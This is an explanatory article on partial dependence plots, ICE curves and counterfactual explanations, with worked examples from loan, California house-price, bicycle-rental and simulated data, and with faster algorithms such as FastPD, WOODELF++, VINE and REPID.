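# Partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations as tools for understanding model behaviour

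## The two methods and the questions they answer

Partial dependence plots and counterfactual explanations are two methods for studying how a trained machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one input variable takes each of its values in turn. A counterfactual explanation is an altered copy of one input for which the model returns a different output. For example, a model might refuse a loan application but approve a copy that lists a smaller debt. Both methods are useful for models too complicated to read directly, such as a neural network or an average over several hundred decision trees. *How Much Can We See?* (2019), a note on measuring explainability, credits partial dependence plots to Friedman (2001). Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, credit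 counterfactual explanations to Wachter and colleagues (2017).

### A loan model

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each row lists one borrower's income, existing debt, age, years in the current job, the sum borrowed, and whether the borrower repaid. The first five columns are the *features*, the input variables of the model, and repayment is the outcome the bank wants to predict. A learning algorithm uses the rows to adjust the numbers inside a model until its predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. After that, the numbers stay fixed. The bank enters the five values for a new applicant, and the model returns one number, the predicted chance of repayment.

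If we ignore how a model computes its output, we can treat it as a *prediction function*, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. The possible inputs include far more combinations of values than the bank's records contain. For example, no 19-year-old applicant has spent thirty years in their current job, but the function still returns a prediction for those values, with no sign that it is a guess.

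The rows the algorithm fits are the *training data*. A careful bank keeps some rows back, perhaps 2,000 of the 10,000, as *holdout data*, and checks the model's predictions against what those 2,000 borrowers did. A model can predict repayment almost perfectly for the other 8,000 borrowers but poorly for these 2,000, because it has fitted chance patterns in the training data that don't hold for anyone else. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that interpretation methods of this kind run on bad models as well as good ones, and that the results can look equally meaningful.

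Two features are *correlated* when one tends to rise or fall as the other rises. For example, borrowers with higher incomes tend to borrow larger sums. The usual measure of correlation picks up only straight-line relationships. If debt is low among the youngest and oldest borrowers and high in between, the correlation between age and debt may be close to zero, even though age predicts debt well. Molnar and colleagues therefore advise checking for dependence of any shape, and most of the literature's warnings about correlation apply to dependence in general.

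An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one feature on the prediction depends on the value of another. For example, an extra 5,000 of debt sharply cuts the predicted chance of repayment for an applicant on a low income but barely changes it for an applicant on a high one. Interaction in this sense is a property of the prediction function, whereas correlation is a property of the borrowers that exists before any model is trained. Either can occur without the other, and each causes its own problems for a partial dependence plot.

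The bank turns the model's prediction into a decision by approving every applicant whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 80 per cent. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the decision changes. With all other inputs held fixed, the boundary may lie at an income of 31,000 for one applicant and 45,000 for another who has more debt.

### The two questions

*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), describes the question behind a partial dependence plot roughly as follows: if a feature had a certain value for everyone, what would the model predict on average? To answer this for income in the bank's model, we set the income in every row to 20,000, leave the other columns unchanged, run the model on all the rows and average the predictions. That average is the *partial dependence* at an income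 of 20,000. We repeat this with 25,000, 30,000 and so on, then connect the averages to draw the *partial dependence plot*.

A counterfactual explanation starts from one applicant. Bordt and colleagues phrase the question it answers as "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Suppose an applicant with a debt of 9,000 has a predicted 74 per cent chance of repayment and is refused. If the debt were 6,000 and nothing else changed, the predicted chance would be 81 per cent and the applicant would be approved. The altered application is a *counterfactual explanation* of the refusal.

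The broader term *counterfactual input* covers any input that someone edits in a chosen respect to see what happens to the output, whether or not the decision changes. The same application with the age raised from 40 to 41 is a counterfactual input, but it is not a counterfactual explanation if the refusal stands. The aim is usually to keep the edit close to the original, since an application with ten times the income might also pass but would help little. How to measure closeness and how to search for such an edit are separate problems.

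A partial dependence plot also uses counterfactual inputs, in the form of thousands of edited rows. The two methods differ in what the user chooses in advance. With a plot, the user chooses the edits and reads off the model's output, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts from a chosen output and involves searching for an edit that produces it.

The methods also differ in scope. Molnar and colleagues classify partial dependence plots as global, because they describe average behaviour over a whole dataset, and counterfactual explanations as local, because they concern a single prediction. Neither can replace the other, because an average over 10,000 borrowers may describe none of them well and, as Bordt and colleagues point out, a change that works for one individual may not work for others.

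The distinction is a little less sharp than the two labels suggest, though. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) observes that local methods, including counterfactuals, have to query the function at inputs other than the one they explain. In the debt example, the two applications lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so we learn a small fact about the function, which is that the boundary runs somewhere between them.

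Neither method requires access to the model's internals. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe such methods as changing inputs and observing outputs, with no knowledge of the model's structure or weights. Some programs that search for counterfactuals use a network's internals to speed up the search, but anyone can check the result by running the model on the original and edited inputs. Both methods therefore work on a regression, a forest of decision trees or a neural network. An outside auditor can apply them to a secret model if the auditor can submit inputs and read the outputs, and has some realistic rows of data to edit for the plot. Neither method can detect differences inside the model that never affect its outputs.

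### Behaviour, mechanism, world

People usually want a curve so they can draw conclusions about how the prediction function behaves, about the *learned mechanism* (the internal computation by which the trained model produces its outputs), or about the world that the data came from. These conclusions need different evidence, and the two methods supply only some of it.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) discusses causes using a small example that can show the difference. A model predicts tomorrow's weather with no record of today's, only a feature for whether the ground is wet. That feature is useful because wet ground carries information about today's weather, which affects tomorrow's. Suppose someone sets the feature to "wet" for every day in the records, then to "dry", and the average predicted chance of rain is higher for "wet".

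The conclusion about behaviour stays closest to this evidence. Over these days, the prediction function returns a higher number on average when the feature is "wet", which is little more than a report of what happened when the model ran. The conclusion becomes an inference only when someone extends it, for example to every single day or to days unlike any in the records, and further runs of the same model can then show whether it holds.

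How a model computes its output is harder to determine, because neither partial dependence plots nor counterfactual explanations can distinguish two models that return the same output for every possible input. For example, one program could multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, while another looks up the answer in a table that lists every combination of features. With a handful of yes-or-no features, the two can return the same number for every input. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two neural networks can also compute exactly the same function in different ways. The same problem arises in cognitive science when researchers compare models with people. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cautions that similar outputs can come from different internal computations, so matching behaviour can make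 two systems look more alike than they are.

A model's behaviour limits which mechanisms could have produced it. If the prediction changes when only the wet-ground feature changes, the computation must use that feature, which rules out every mechanism that ignores it. Many other mechanisms remain possible, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to choose among them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal representations and computations of neural networks. Evidence from inside the model also has limits. Work by He and colleagues treats each examination of a model's internals as an experiment with a finite number of trials, and what it can establish depends partly on which internal parts the experimenter can record and alter.

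The literature uses the word "mechanism" loosely, which can mislead newcomers. When Molnar and colleagues write in *General Pitfalls* that a partial dependence plot gives insight into a model's mechanism, they mean that it shows which features the prediction function depends on. That is a statement about behaviour in the sense used here.

Evidence on whether wet ground causes rain has to come from outside the model, either from an experiment or from knowledge of how wet ground and rain come about. Hosing down the street does not change tomorrow's weather, yet the average prediction rises when the feature changes from "dry" to "wet". It would rise for a very good forecasting model too, since wet ground is a sign of rain to come. Knowing every step of the internal computation would not help, because the computation contains the same association and no information about the effect of wetting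 the ground. Bordt and colleagues list the belief that explanations reveal causal relations in the real world among the known errors of interpretation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly advises treating mechanisms found inside a model as a source of hypotheses about the outside domain, which still need testing there.

In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that a model which predicts well can help to answer questions about associations in the world, such as how often rain follows a day with wet ground, provided that the scientist starts with a precise question, picks a method that fits it and estimates the error. They treat the model as a whole, as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and do not try to give its individual parts a meaning. The model's behaviour can therefore help to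 answer questions about the world even when its mechanism is not understood. Questions about the world are still further from the evidence than questions about behaviour or mechanism, because studying the model alone can in principle explain its mechanism but cannot answer a question about the weather.

Freiesleben and colleagues also distinguish an auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical norms, from a scientist, who trusts the model after enough checking and hopes to learn from it. Suppose both have the bank's plot for age, and it rises. The auditor has learned that the model's predictions go up, on average, when ages go up and nothing else changes, which may be all she needs to start asking questions about discrimination. An economist who wants to know whether people repay more reliably as they grow older still has much more work to do. The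 auditor may also want to record the model's prediction for the applicant aged 19 with thirty years in the job, since it is a fact about the model, but that prediction is worthless to the economist because no such borrower exists.

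## House prices in California: computing and reading a partial dependence plot

Friedman (2001) introduced the partial dependence plot in *Greedy Function Approximation*, a paper mainly about gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding up hundreds of small decision trees. A person can read one small tree but not a sum of several hundred, so he proposed plotting the model's average prediction against one or two features at a time.

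Friedman tried the plot on the chemistry of garnets and on a survey of shoppers. The California house price example comes from *Boosting and Additive Trees*, a chapter of *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), the textbook he wrote with Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani.

### The house-price model

Each row of the data describes a neighbourhood in the 1990 census, not a single house. The textbook gives the number of neighbourhoods as 20,460, but the dataset's own description, reproduced in the documentation of the Python library skops, gives 20,640, so the textbook has probably swapped two digits. The outcome is the median house value in the neighbourhood. The eight features are median income, average occupancy (people per household), median house age, average number of rooms, average number of bedrooms, population, latitude and longitude.

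Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman trained a boosted model on a random 80 per cent of the rows and held out the other 20 per cent. Boosting starts from one constant prediction for every neighbourhood. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's correction (here a tenth) to the prediction, and repeats. Each tree had six leaves, so it sorted the neighbourhoods into six groups with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether median income is above some threshold, and assigned one number to each group.

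After 800 trees, the model was wrong by 31,000 dollars on average, compared with 89,000 dollars for always predicting the overall median. The error on the holdout rows fell steadily as the number of trees grew and then levelled off, with no sign that the model had started to fit chance patterns.

The first step was to rank the features by how much the questions about each one had reduced the squared error during training. Median income came first, and longitude, latitude and average occupancy each scored about half as high. This ranking doesn't show how predicted prices change with each feature. Occupancy could score highly because predicted prices rise with crowding, fall with it, or do one and then the other. To find out which, we need a curve of predicted price against occupancy.

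### Computing the curve

Write $x_S$ for the feature or features we want to plot and $x_C$ for all the others. The partial dependence of the prediction function $f$ on $x_S$ is

$$PD(x_S) = E_{X_C}[f(x_S, X_C)]$$

where $E_{X_C}$ means the average over the values that the other features take in the population. In practice we only have $n$ rows of data, so we average over those:

$$\widehat{PD}(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_S, x_C^{(i)})$$

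Here $x_C^{(i)}$ stands for the recorded values of the other features in row $i$. For the income curve, $x_S$ is median income and $x_C^{(i)}$ holds the other seven values for neighbourhood $i$.

We can compute partial dependence by hand for a small function of two features, such as $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$. Suppose the data has four rows, in which $x_2$ is 0, 0, 1 and 3. To plot the partial dependence on $x_1$, we set $x_1$ to 0 in all four rows and average the values of $f$, then do the same for 1 and 2.

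| Row | $x_2$ | $f$ at $x_1 = 0$ | $f$ at $x_1 = 1$ | $f$ at $x_1 = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The averages lie on the line $3x_1$, but only in the third row does the prediction go up by 3 when $x_1$ goes up by 1. It goes up by 2 in the first two rows and by 5 in the fourth. The separate lines for the four rows are called *ICE curves* (individual conditional expectation curves), and the partial dependence plot is their average.

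The slope of 3 also depends partly on the data. In *Model Interpretation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) give the rule for any function of the form $\beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_{12}x_1x_2$. Its partial dependence on $x_1$ is a line with slope $\beta_1 + \beta_{12}\mu_2$, where $\mu_2$ is the mean of $x_2$. In the example, that is 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. If we used other rows, in which $x_2$ had a mean of 4, the same model would have a slope of 6. Two people can therefore plot the same model over different datasets and correctly get different curves.

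### When the average keeps the right shape

For some functions, averaging does no harm to the shape of the curve. Suppose the plotted feature contributes a separate term, so that $f = g(x_S) + h(x_C)$. Then

$$PD(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)]$$

and because the last term doesn't involve $x_S$, the curve is $g$ moved up or down by a constant. If the plotted feature contributes a factor instead, so that $f = g(x_S) \cdot h(x_C)$, then

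$$PD(x_S) = g(x_S) \cdot E[h(X_C)]$$

and the curve is $g$ multiplied by a constant. Both results hold even when the features are correlated, because we fix $x_S$ and average over the other features alone.

The function in the table has the multiplicative form, since $2x_1 + x_1x_2 = x_1(2 + x_2)$, and the average of $2 + x_2$ over the four rows is 3. The plot therefore correctly shows a straight line through zero for every row, but its slope is wrong for three of them. For other functions of this form, the plot can be more misleading. If $h$ averages to zero, the plot is flat whatever $g$ is, and if the average is negative, the plot is upside down for every row in which $h$ is positive.

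Friedman's analysis of a survey of shoppers is a real example of the additive form. He predicted income from 13 other answers on 9,409 questionnaires from the San Francisco Bay Area, and found that trees with only two leaves did about as well as larger ones. A two-leaf tree uses only one feature, so a sum of such trees is a sum of single-feature functions, and the partial dependence plots describe the model completely. In the plot for age, predicted income rises up to the 45–54 group and then falls.

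We usually don't know in advance whether a model has such a simple form. Friedman suggested computing the partial dependence on the plotted features and on all the remaining features, then adding or multiplying the two. If the result correlates closely with the model's predictions on the training data, the model is close to additive or multiplicative and the plot describes it well. He also suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows and seeing how far the curves stray from the average.

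### Reading the California plots

The curve for median income rises throughout and is nearly straight over the range where most neighbourhoods lie. Predicted house value generally falls as average occupancy rises. The curve for the average number of rooms is lowest at about three rooms and rises on both sides. The single-feature plots share a vertical scale, so readers can see that the average prediction changes much more with income than with house age.

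The curves are slightly jagged because a sum of trees can only change in steps. Boosting does not force these steps to form a smooth trend, so *Boosting and Additive Trees* attributes the smooth trends in most of these plots to the data. Small marks along the bottom of each plot divide the neighbourhoods into tenths. The marks are far apart towards the right-hand end because few neighbourhoods have such high values, and *Boosting and Additive Trees* warns that the curves are less certain there.

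The plot for house age is nearly flat, which is puzzling because the importance ranking suggests that house age made a real contribution to the model. If questions about house age reduced the error during training, changing the age should change at least some of the predictions. The average may be hiding an interaction, so a further plot shows house age together with average occupancy.

In a two-feature plot, $x_S$ contains two features. We choose a pair of values, such as an age of 40 years and an occupancy of 1.5, write both into every row and average the predictions. Repeating this for every pair on a grid gives a surface instead of a curve. In the California model, the surface is almost flat along the age axis where occupancy is above two, but below two the prediction depends strongly on age. The single-feature curve for age averaged these two cases together.

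Friedman had found something similar in the garnets, where the model predicted the concentration of titanium from eleven other variables. Gallium made very little difference to the prediction when zirconium was at its lowest value, but its effect grew as zirconium increased. Zirconium's effect depended on gallium in the same way.

We can also calculate the size of an interaction at a single point. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model's average prediction is 5. Fixing one feature at a certain value raises the average to 10, and fixing only the other feature lowers it to 3. The separate effects are therefore +5 and −2, so without an interaction, fixing both would give an average of 5 + 5 − 2 = 8. The average is actually 12, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 4.

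Latitude and longitude are hard to interpret separately, so the textbook plots them together as a map of California. The average prediction is high near the coast, especially in the Bay Area and between Los Angeles and San Diego. It is considerably lower in the north, the Central Valley and the south-eastern desert.

To compute the partial dependence map, we move every neighbourhood in the state to San Francisco, keeping its income, occupancy and houses unchanged, and average the model's predictions. We then do the same for Fresno and each of the other locations. A map of house prices would instead average the prices of the neighbourhoods actually in each place, so the prices around San Francisco would partly reflect the high incomes there. The textbook calls the partial dependence result an extra premium for location, which is reasonable as long as we remember that the premium is in the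 model's predictions. Some of the relocated neighbourhoods are unlike any in the data, which becomes a serious problem when features are strongly correlated.

The two averages can differ even for a simple function. Suppose $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. The partial dependence on $x_1$ has a slope of 1, which is what $x_1$ contributes. If we instead average the predictions of the rows that have each value of $x_1$, a formula from Liu and colleagues gives a slope of 1.5, because $x_2$ is on average half a unit higher when $x_1$ is one unit higher. Averaging over matching rows can even produce a strong trend for a feature that the function does not use.

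### Choosing the grid

We also have to choose the feature values at which to compute a partial dependence plot. When a feature has a few extreme values, it is better to put the points at quantiles, for example at every fifth percentile, than to space them evenly. Suppose average occupancy is between 2 and 4 in nearly all neighbourhoods but reaches 40 in a handful. If we spread 20 points evenly from 0 to 40, only one falls between 2 and 4, and the rest are at occupancies that few or no neighbourhoods have. Quantiles leave about the same number of rows between each point and the next, so the curve is most detailed where there is most data.

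Any grid can miss a narrow effect, though. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) describes a model of television audiences with a sharp peak between 11:30 and 13:00. A plot with points at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 would miss the peak. The paper also describes a hypothetical fraud model that has learned to assign a higher risk to users who leave their annual salary at the default value of 60,000. Even a grid of 1,000 points might skip that value. A quantile grid would probably include it if the default were common, since a value shared by 5 per cent of users spans about five percentiles, but it could easily miss a rare one.

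In a model made of trees, the prediction can change only when the feature crosses one of the thresholds where the trees split, so computing the average once for each interval between thresholds gives the exact curve. Wettenstein and colleagues call the result a full partial dependence plot. For the transaction amount in a fraud-detection model, 66 points were enough to draw this curve, while a plot with 100 evenly spaced points put some jumps in the wrong place. The drawback is that a large model may have thousands of thresholds for a single feature.

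### The cost of the average, and faster methods for trees

The direct method runs the model once for every row at every grid point, so one curve with 20,000 neighbourhoods and 20 grid points takes 400,000 predictions. A two-feature plot on a 20-by-20 grid takes 8 million, and plots for all 28 pairs of the eight California features take 224 million. *Partial Dependence Plots*, a documentation page for the popular Python library scikit-learn, repeats the California example with a neural network and leaves out the two-feature plot because of the computation time.

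Using a random sample of the rows reduces the cost, but makes the averages less precise. Friedman also described a shortcut for trees that does not go back to the data at all. It uses only the tree and a record of how many training rows took each branch:

1. Start at the top of the tree with a weight of 1.
2. If the question is about the plotted feature, follow the branch that fits the chosen value.
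3. If the question is about another feature, follow both branches, and multiply the weight on each by the fraction of training rows that took it.
4. At the end, average the values in the leaves, using the weights.

The shortcut is fast, but it can give the wrong answer when features are correlated. Suppose a tree splits first on income, then splits the high-income neighbourhoods on occupancy, predicting 400,000 dollars for low occupancy and 200,000 for high. Half of all neighbourhoods have low occupancy, but 80 per cent of the high-income ones do. The true partial dependence at a high income is 300,000 dollars, because we give every neighbourhood a high income and half of them have low occupancy. The shortcut gives 360,000, because it weights the two predictions using only the neighbourhoods that really had high incomes.

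If we rebuild the tree to split on occupancy first and income second, every prediction stays the same, but the shortcut now gives 300,000. Liu and colleagues object to this property in particular, because an explanation of a model's behaviour shouldn't depend on the order of a tree's splits. They also point out that more data does not remove the error.

The FastPD algorithm returns the same averages as the direct method. It first sends the data through each tree and records which rows reach each leaf, with rows following both branches wherever a split uses a plotted feature. It can then look up the average for any grid value without going through the rows again. Its running time grows with the number of rows plus the number of grid points, whereas the direct method's grows with the product of the two.

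WOODELF++, an algorithm by Wettenstein and colleagues, also computes exact averages and is even faster. They timed the three methods on a fraud-detection dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features, using a model of 100 trees and computing the plots for every feature or every pair of features. The WOODELF++ times are for an ordinary processor.

| Task | scikit-learn, direct method | FastPD | WOODELF++ |
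|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, 5 grid points | 58.5 minutes | 99 seconds | 14.5 seconds |
| One feature, 100 grid points | 19 hours (estimate) | 99 seconds | 14.8 seconds |
| Two features, 5-by-5 grid | 35 days (estimate) | 130 seconds | 19 seconds |

With either of the new algorithms, a finer grid adds almost no computation, which makes full partial dependence plots practical. Neither algorithm works directly on a neural network, though. One could train a tree model to imitate the network and plot the tree model's partial dependence instead, but any difference between the two models would affect the plot.

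### Uses in science, banking and training

Ecologists were among the early users of partial dependence plots. The textbook describes a model of where the Black Oreo Dory, a deep-water fish, lives around New Zealand. The model is based on 17,000 trawls, 2,353 of which caught the fish. Its partial dependence plots show that catches are likely within a clear range of depths and are far more frequent in colder water. Wettenstein and colleagues also cite uses in healthcare and economics, including Sebastian Gnat's 2024 analysis of property prices in the Polish city of Szczecin.

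In 2018, Liu and colleagues in Wells Fargo's model risk group described partial dependence plots as the most popular tool for studying how a complicated model's output depends on its inputs. They considered the plots reliable when features are only weakly correlated. Features in bank data are often more strongly correlated, and most of their paper is about other plots for that situation.

In all these uses, someone trains a model and then looks at the curve. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, do the reverse. They start from a curve that an expert already believes in and train a neural network to match it. During training, the network minimises

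$$(1-\lambda) \times \text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{gap between its partial dependence and the known curve}$$

where both parts are average squared differences and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the curve counts. The expert doesn't need to know the curve exactly. It is enough to know the form of the equation, because the method can estimate the constants in it as training goes on.

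One of their tests used artificial data from the formula

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_0x_1) + 20(x_2 - 0.5)^2 + 10x_3 + 5x_4 + \text{noise}$$

together with five features that have no effect. They constrained the partial dependence on the pair $x_0$ and $x_1$. Because this pair contributes a separate term, the correct surface is simply $10\sin(\pi x_0x_1)$ plus a constant, by the additive result above. Networks with the constraint predicted new data better than networks without it, whether they had 300, 150 or 50 training examples, and their partial dependence was closer to the correct surface.

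The best results came from enforcing the correct surface on an evenly spaced grid instead of at the data points. The advice for drawing a plot is the opposite, because readers want to avoid regions with little data, where the model has learned little. In training, the expert's knowledge is most useful in those regions. The constrained networks also did better on test examples with $x_0$ above 0.75 when all training examples above that value were removed.

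However, the constraint applies only to the average. A network could match the expert's curve perfectly and still respond too strongly to a feature in half the rows and too weakly in the other half.

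## A flat average curve made of opposite individual effects

If increasing a feature raises the prediction in half of the rows and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the feature's partial dependence plot is flat. A reader who sees only the plot may conclude that the model ignores the feature, although changing the feature would change the prediction in nearly every row. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) gave an example of this in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* and proposed drawing the curve for each row alongside the average.

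### Two slopes that cancel

They generated 1,000 rows of artificial data from the equation

$$Y = 0.2X_1 - 5X_2 + 10X_2\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \ge 0} + \text{noise}$$

The three features are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{X_3 \ge 0}$ equals 1 when $X_3$ is zero or more and 0 when it is negative. When $X_3$ is negative, the third term is zero and $Y$ falls by 5 for each one-unit increase in $X_2$. Otherwise, the slope is −5 + 10 = 5, so $Y$ rises by 5.

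The table works out the partial dependence on $X_2$. It leaves out $0.2X_1$, which averages to zero, and the noise.

| Value given to $X_2$ | Rows with $X_3 < 0$ | Rows with $X_3 \ge 0$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

In symbols,

$$PD(x_2) = 0.2E[X_1] - 5x_2 + 10x_2 \cdot P(X_3 \ge 0) = 0 - 5x_2 + 5x_2 = 0$$

The effects cancel only because half of the rows have $X_3 \ge 0$. If 520 of the 1,000 rows did, the average curve would have a slope of −5 + 10 × 0.52 = 0.2.

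Goldstein and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on the data, and its partial dependence plot for $X_2$ was almost flat. Yet a scatterplot of $X_2$ against $Y$ shows that the variables are related, because the points form two crossing bands. The plot for $X_3$ is also flat, since flipping the switch changes the outcome by $10X_2$, which averages to zero. By the equation, only $X_1$ has a sloping curve, and it has little effect on the outcome.

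### Individual curves, centred and differentiated

An ICE plot shows the ICE curves of all the rows together. The curve for row $i$ is $f(x_S, x_C^{(i)})$, one of the terms that partial dependence averages. In the simulation, the ICE plot for $X_2$ shows a group of rising lines and a group of falling lines, with the flat average between them.

Real data is seldom so tidy. Curves often start at very different heights, which makes it hard to compare their shapes. A *centred ICE plot* removes the differences in height by subtracting each curve's value at a reference point $x^*$:

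$$f^{(i)}_{\text{cent}}(x_S) = f(x_S, x_C^{(i)}) - f(x^*, x_C^{(i)})$$

Goldstein and colleagues recommend the feature's lowest or highest value as the reference point. With the lowest value, every curve starts at zero, and its height at the right-hand end is the total change in that row's prediction.

In a random forest that predicts house prices in Boston neighbourhoods, the partial dependence plot for the age of the housing is nearly flat, with perhaps a slight fall. Centring the curves for individual neighbourhoods shows that some clearly rise and others fall. By the right-hand end, they differ by up to about 14 per cent of the whole range of prices.

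A *derivative ICE plot* shows the slope of each curve at each value of the feature, usually with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. This helps find where in the feature's range the rows begin to respond differently. In the Boston model, the slopes are all close to zero until the age feature reaches about 60, after which some are positive and others negative. In the simulation, the slopes for $X_3$ differ only between about −0.025 and 0.025, which is where the model learned to put the switch.

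Opposite effects also appeared in data from a clinical trial. Goldstein and colleagues modelled depression scores after 15 weeks for 156 patients treated with either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but switching individual patients from therapy to the drug changed their predicted scores by anything from −3 to +3 points, a range they describe as highly clinically significant. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

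### A test for interaction

Centred curves also provide a test for interactions. If the feature contributes a separate term, so that $f = g(x_S) + h(x_C)$, then row $i$ has the centred curve

$$g(x_S) + h(x_C^{(i)}) - g(x^*) - h(x_C^{(i)}) = g(x_S) - g(x^*)$$

Nothing in this expression depends on the row, so all the centred curves coincide. Conversely, if all the centred curves coincide, every prediction equals a shared curve plus a constant for the row, so the feature has no interaction in the model over the data examined. The model could still have an interaction at values between the grid points, or for a kind of row that the data doesn't contain.

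Multiplicative functions fail the test for additivity even when their partial dependence plots have the right shape. For $f = x_1(2 + x_2)$, the centred individual curves for $x_1$ are straight lines with different slopes that pass through a common point. A partial dependence plot alone cannot show whether a model is additive, because parallel curves and crossing curves can have the same average.

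When the curves don't coincide, the model has an interaction, but it may have learned it from noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore suggest a visual test of whether the interaction is also present in the process that produced the data:

1. Fit an additive model to the data, in which the chosen feature has no interactions.
2. Create new outcomes by adding the model's errors back to its predictions in scrambled form, for example with their signs flipped at random.
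3. Train the original type of model on these outcomes and draw its ICE plot.
4. Repeat this until there are 19 such plots, then hide the real one among them.

A viewer guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking out the real plot. The plot from the depression trial was easy to pick out. A plot of acidity and predicted wine quality was much harder to distinguish from the artificial ones, so it gave only weak evidence of an interaction.

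### Bicycle rentals: several averages in place of one

An ICE plot has too many curves to summarise a model, and a partial dependence plot has only one. A compromise is to draw an average curve for each group of rows that respond similarly. In *VINE*, Britton (2019) did this for a gradient boosting model trained on 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle-rental scheme. The partial dependence plot for the hour of the day has large peaks at the morning and evening rush hours, but the average curve for weekends and holidays has much smaller peaks and rises more steadily.

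The company would be wrong to plan for a Sunday using the overall curve, which mixes commuting days with days when few people commute. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, found the same difference between working and non-working days in bicycle-rental data. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that the effect of the hour also depends on temperature, more strongly on non-working days. Even a curve for non-working days alone therefore averages over rather different cases.

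Britton's algorithm, VINE, finds its groups in four steps:

1. Compute the ICE curves for one feature.
2. Cluster the rows whose curves have similar slopes.
3. For each cluster, find the single yes-or-no question about a feature that best separates its rows from all the others.
4. Merge clusters whose questions are nearly the same.

The third step labelled one of the clusters "not a working day", without the analyst having to suspect that working days mattered. VINE also found groups in the temperature plot. The overall curve spikes at around 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The spike is higher in the late afternoon and evening, while predicted rentals in the morning and early afternoon stay mostly flat until it is very hot. On warm winter days, the spike is especially high and comes at a lower temperature. Britton notes that a company with only the overall curve might cut its fleet for the whole winter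 and miss the demand on those days.

To measure how much information the curves contain, Britton tried to reconstruct the model's predictions by reading one value per feature off the curves and adding those values up. VINE's curves gave better reconstructions than partial dependence plots on all three datasets he tried, and better than the full set of ICE curves on two. He suspects that ICE curves did badly because they include predictions for unrealistic inputs. Another likely reason is that the sum counts an interaction twice, once in the curve for each of the two features.

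### Splitting the rows, step by step

VINE has some awkward properties. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and because each cluster gets its own question, a row can match two descriptions or none. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, give an example in which five clusters merge into three, two of which still contain curves of quite different shapes. Their own algorithm, REPID, forms the groups and their descriptions together, by growing a decision tree:

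1. Compute the ICE curves for the chosen feature and subtract each curve's own average from it.
2. At every grid point, take the squared distance between each curve and the average curve, and add up all these distances. The total measures how much the curves disagree.
3. Try every possible cut on every other feature. For each cut, calculate the total separately in the two groups, using each group's own average curve, and add the two results.
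4. Keep the cut that leaves the smallest sum.
5. Repeat inside each group. Stop when the groups become too small, the tree reaches a set depth, or the next cut would help much less than the last one.

We can do this by hand for four rows from the equation at the start of this section, using grid points of −1, 0 and 1 for $X_2$.

| Row | $X_1$ | $X_3$ | Centred curve at −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
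| A | −0.5 | −0.6 | 5, 0, −5 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.2 | 5, 0, −5 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.3 | −5, 0, 5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | −5, 0, 5 |

The average curve is zero everywhere, so each row contributes 25 + 0 + 25 = 50 and the total is 200. A cut on $X_3$ between −0.6 and −0.2 puts A in a group of its own, where it contributes nothing, but leaves B with C and D, so the sum falls only to about 133. The best cut on $X_1$ gives the same sum. A cut on $X_3$ between −0.2 and 0.3 puts A with B and C with D, and the sum falls to zero. The algorithm therefore chooses this cut and replaces the flat line with two lines, one falling and one rising.

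In *REPID*, Herbinger and colleagues tested the algorithm on a harder version of the same problem, with 500 rows and a random forest. The slope for the plotted feature was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other features. The first cut used the more influential of these two features and removed 83.5 per cent of the disagreement between the curves. Cutting each resulting group on the other feature brought the total to 97.5 per cent. The algorithm didn't use any of the three irrelevant features.

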